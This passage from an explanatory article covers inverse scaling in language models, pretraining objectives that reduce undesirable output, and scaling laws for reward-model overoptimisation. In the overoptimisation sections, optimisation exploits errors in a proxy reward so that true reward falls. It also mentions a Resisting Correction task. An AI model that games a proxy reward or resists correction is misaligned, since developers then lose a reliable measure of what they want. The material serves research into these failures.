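The four proposed causes differ in how much they involve the training objective. Unwanted imitation involves it most directly, because a model that matches its training text more closely will also reproduce the errors in it. But the only prize task in this group, Modus Tollens, is weak evidence. The right answer to every question is "Yes", so a slight general preference for "No" is enough to bring a model's score close to zero. Most models scored near either 100% or 0%.

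McKenzie and colleagues cite a better example from Codex, OpenAI's early code-writing model. Larger versions wrote more correct code overall, but subtle bugs in the prompt lowered their results by more than they did for smaller versions. In the training data, buggy code is probably followed by more buggy code. The larger models had learned to continue this pattern, even though they could write better code.

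When a strong prior is involved, the training objective's role in the failure is less clear. Training on web text strongly rewards predicting "fonder" after "Absence makes the heart grow". Web text rarely contains an instruction to end that sentence with "heavy", so a model that followed such an instruction could have practically the same average training loss as one that did not. The failure then comes from how the model generalises, which the objective largely does not determine.

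The decline on distractor tasks depends on the order in which models learn skills. In Michaud and colleagues' skill model, that order depends on the training data, so adding text that requires the harder skill could shorten or remove the decline. Misleading examples are part of the prompt. Adding more examples to the prompt improved the trends on four tasks, including Prompt Injection and Modus Tollens, but every model tested did worse on Sig Figs.

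Most of the declines appeared in models from several developers, which suggests that the declines do not depend on one company's training text. But these models were all trained to predict the next token, mostly on text from the internet, so their shared results cannot separate the effect of the loss function from the effect of what large collections of web text have in common.

Later training can change the trend in either direction. Reinforcement learning from human feedback has reversed the tendency of larger models to repeat common misconceptions. On the Resisting Correction task, however, inverse scaling was stronger in some models fine-tuned to follow instructions or satisfy human preferences.

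#### Changing the pretraining objective

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested several pretraining objectives meant to reduce undesirable output such as offensive comments, personal information and poor code. A reward model, trained to estimate human preferences, scored the pretraining text. In the most successful method, conditional training, the language model learned to predict tokens given those scores, so after training, users can prompt it for the kind of text that scores well.

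Conditional training reduced the rate of undesirable output by up to a factor of ten, both without a prompt and with prompts designed to provoke it. Performance on other tasks was about the same as after ordinary pretraining. Conditional training also worked much better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on feedback.

*Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) compares all five methods and reports two exceptions to the success of conditional training. Filtering, which removes low-scoring text, did better on the HumanEval coding test. Unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of low-scoring text, was more resistant to prompts designed to provoke toxic output.

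Filtering changes only the data. Conditional training keeps the usual prediction loss but adds information about quality to the data, while unlikelihood training changes the loss function. The success of conditional training shows that a model trained with next-token prediction can learn from undesirable text without reproducing it by default.

The results show that the pretraining objective affects how often a model produces undesirable text. Testing whether it also changes the trend with model size would require the same comparison at several sizes.

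### Optimising a proxy reward too far

McKenzie and colleagues compare inverse scaling to the effect of optimising a proxy reward, a learned or simplified score that stands in for what developers want. They see next-token loss as a proxy too, in this case for usefulness. The best measurements of the effect are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022).

Human judgments are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. They used its labels on pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, which provided the proxy reward. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy in one of two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy selects the one it scores highest. Reinforcement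 learning instead trains the language model itself to write answers that the proxy scores highly.

They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the answers had moved from those of the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average difference between the log-probabilities that the optimised and starting models give to the optimised model's answers. Its square root is d:

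d = √KL(optimised model ‖ starting model)

For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The true reward, measured relative to the starting model, followed a different formula for each method:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. In both formulas, the true reward rises at first, reaches a peak and then falls. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the reward is α²/(4β). With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the true reward is d(1 − 0.1d):

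| Distance from the starting model, d | True reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

The proxy reward can keep rising throughout. These round numbers only illustrate the shape, because reaching d = 5 by best-of-n sampling would take about 200 billion answers per prompt. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000, where d is about 3.2.

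#### Why the true reward falls

Random errors in the proxy are not enough to explain the decline. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. When one selects answers for a high proxy score, the expected gain in true reward is:

gain in true reward = gain in proxy × Var(true)/(Var(true) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. The true reward still rises whenever the proxy does, but more slowly. A fall in the true reward must therefore have another cause, such as a kind of answer that the proxy consistently overrates and that optimisation makes more common.

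#### Optimisation and model size

The horizontal axis of these curves measures optimisation, and model size is fixed along each curve, so a downturn does not mean that larger models do worse. The same caution applies to Gema and colleagues' 2025 finding that accuracy on some tasks falls as a model reasons for longer, because the axis there is the length of the reasoning.

When Gao and colleagues did vary size, they found little sign that larger models overoptimise more. They optimised language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The larger one started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but the true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and true reward was nearly the same. Making the reward model larger generally raised the true reward, as did training it on more comparisons.

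KL divergence is also a poor way to compare reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point than best-of-n sampling did for the same improvement, partly because a model can change in ways that have nothing to do with the reward. The two methods looked more alike in plots of the true reward against the proxy reward.

#### Later tests

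Some newer methods train a language model directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods can overoptimise too. It measured each model's win rate, the share of its answers that GPT-4 judged better than reference answers. The reinforcement-learning formula of Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Overoptimisation therefore does not require an explicit proxy reward, although GPT-4's judgments are only a stand-in for human ones.

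Gao and colleagues had found no simple law for how the constants depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one for the best gain that a given amount of data allows. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence:

gain in true reward ∝ √min(log M, K)

The idea comes from picking the best of many random draws. The expected maximum of n draws from a normal distribution grows roughly as √(2 ln n), so each further improvement takes many more draws. Moving further from the starting model lets a developer select more strongly, but only as far as the comparisons show which answers are better. Once this distance, K, exceeds log M, where M is the number of comparisons, the data limit the gain, and further optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons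 raises that limit by only about 15%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law on up to 300,000 comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the source of true rewards. The law accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation in the results. It fit well for proxy models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, for both noisy and noiseless preferences, and for both best-of-n sampling and another optimisation method. The law describes how much improvement the data can support, so its curve levels off where those of Gao and colleagues turn down.
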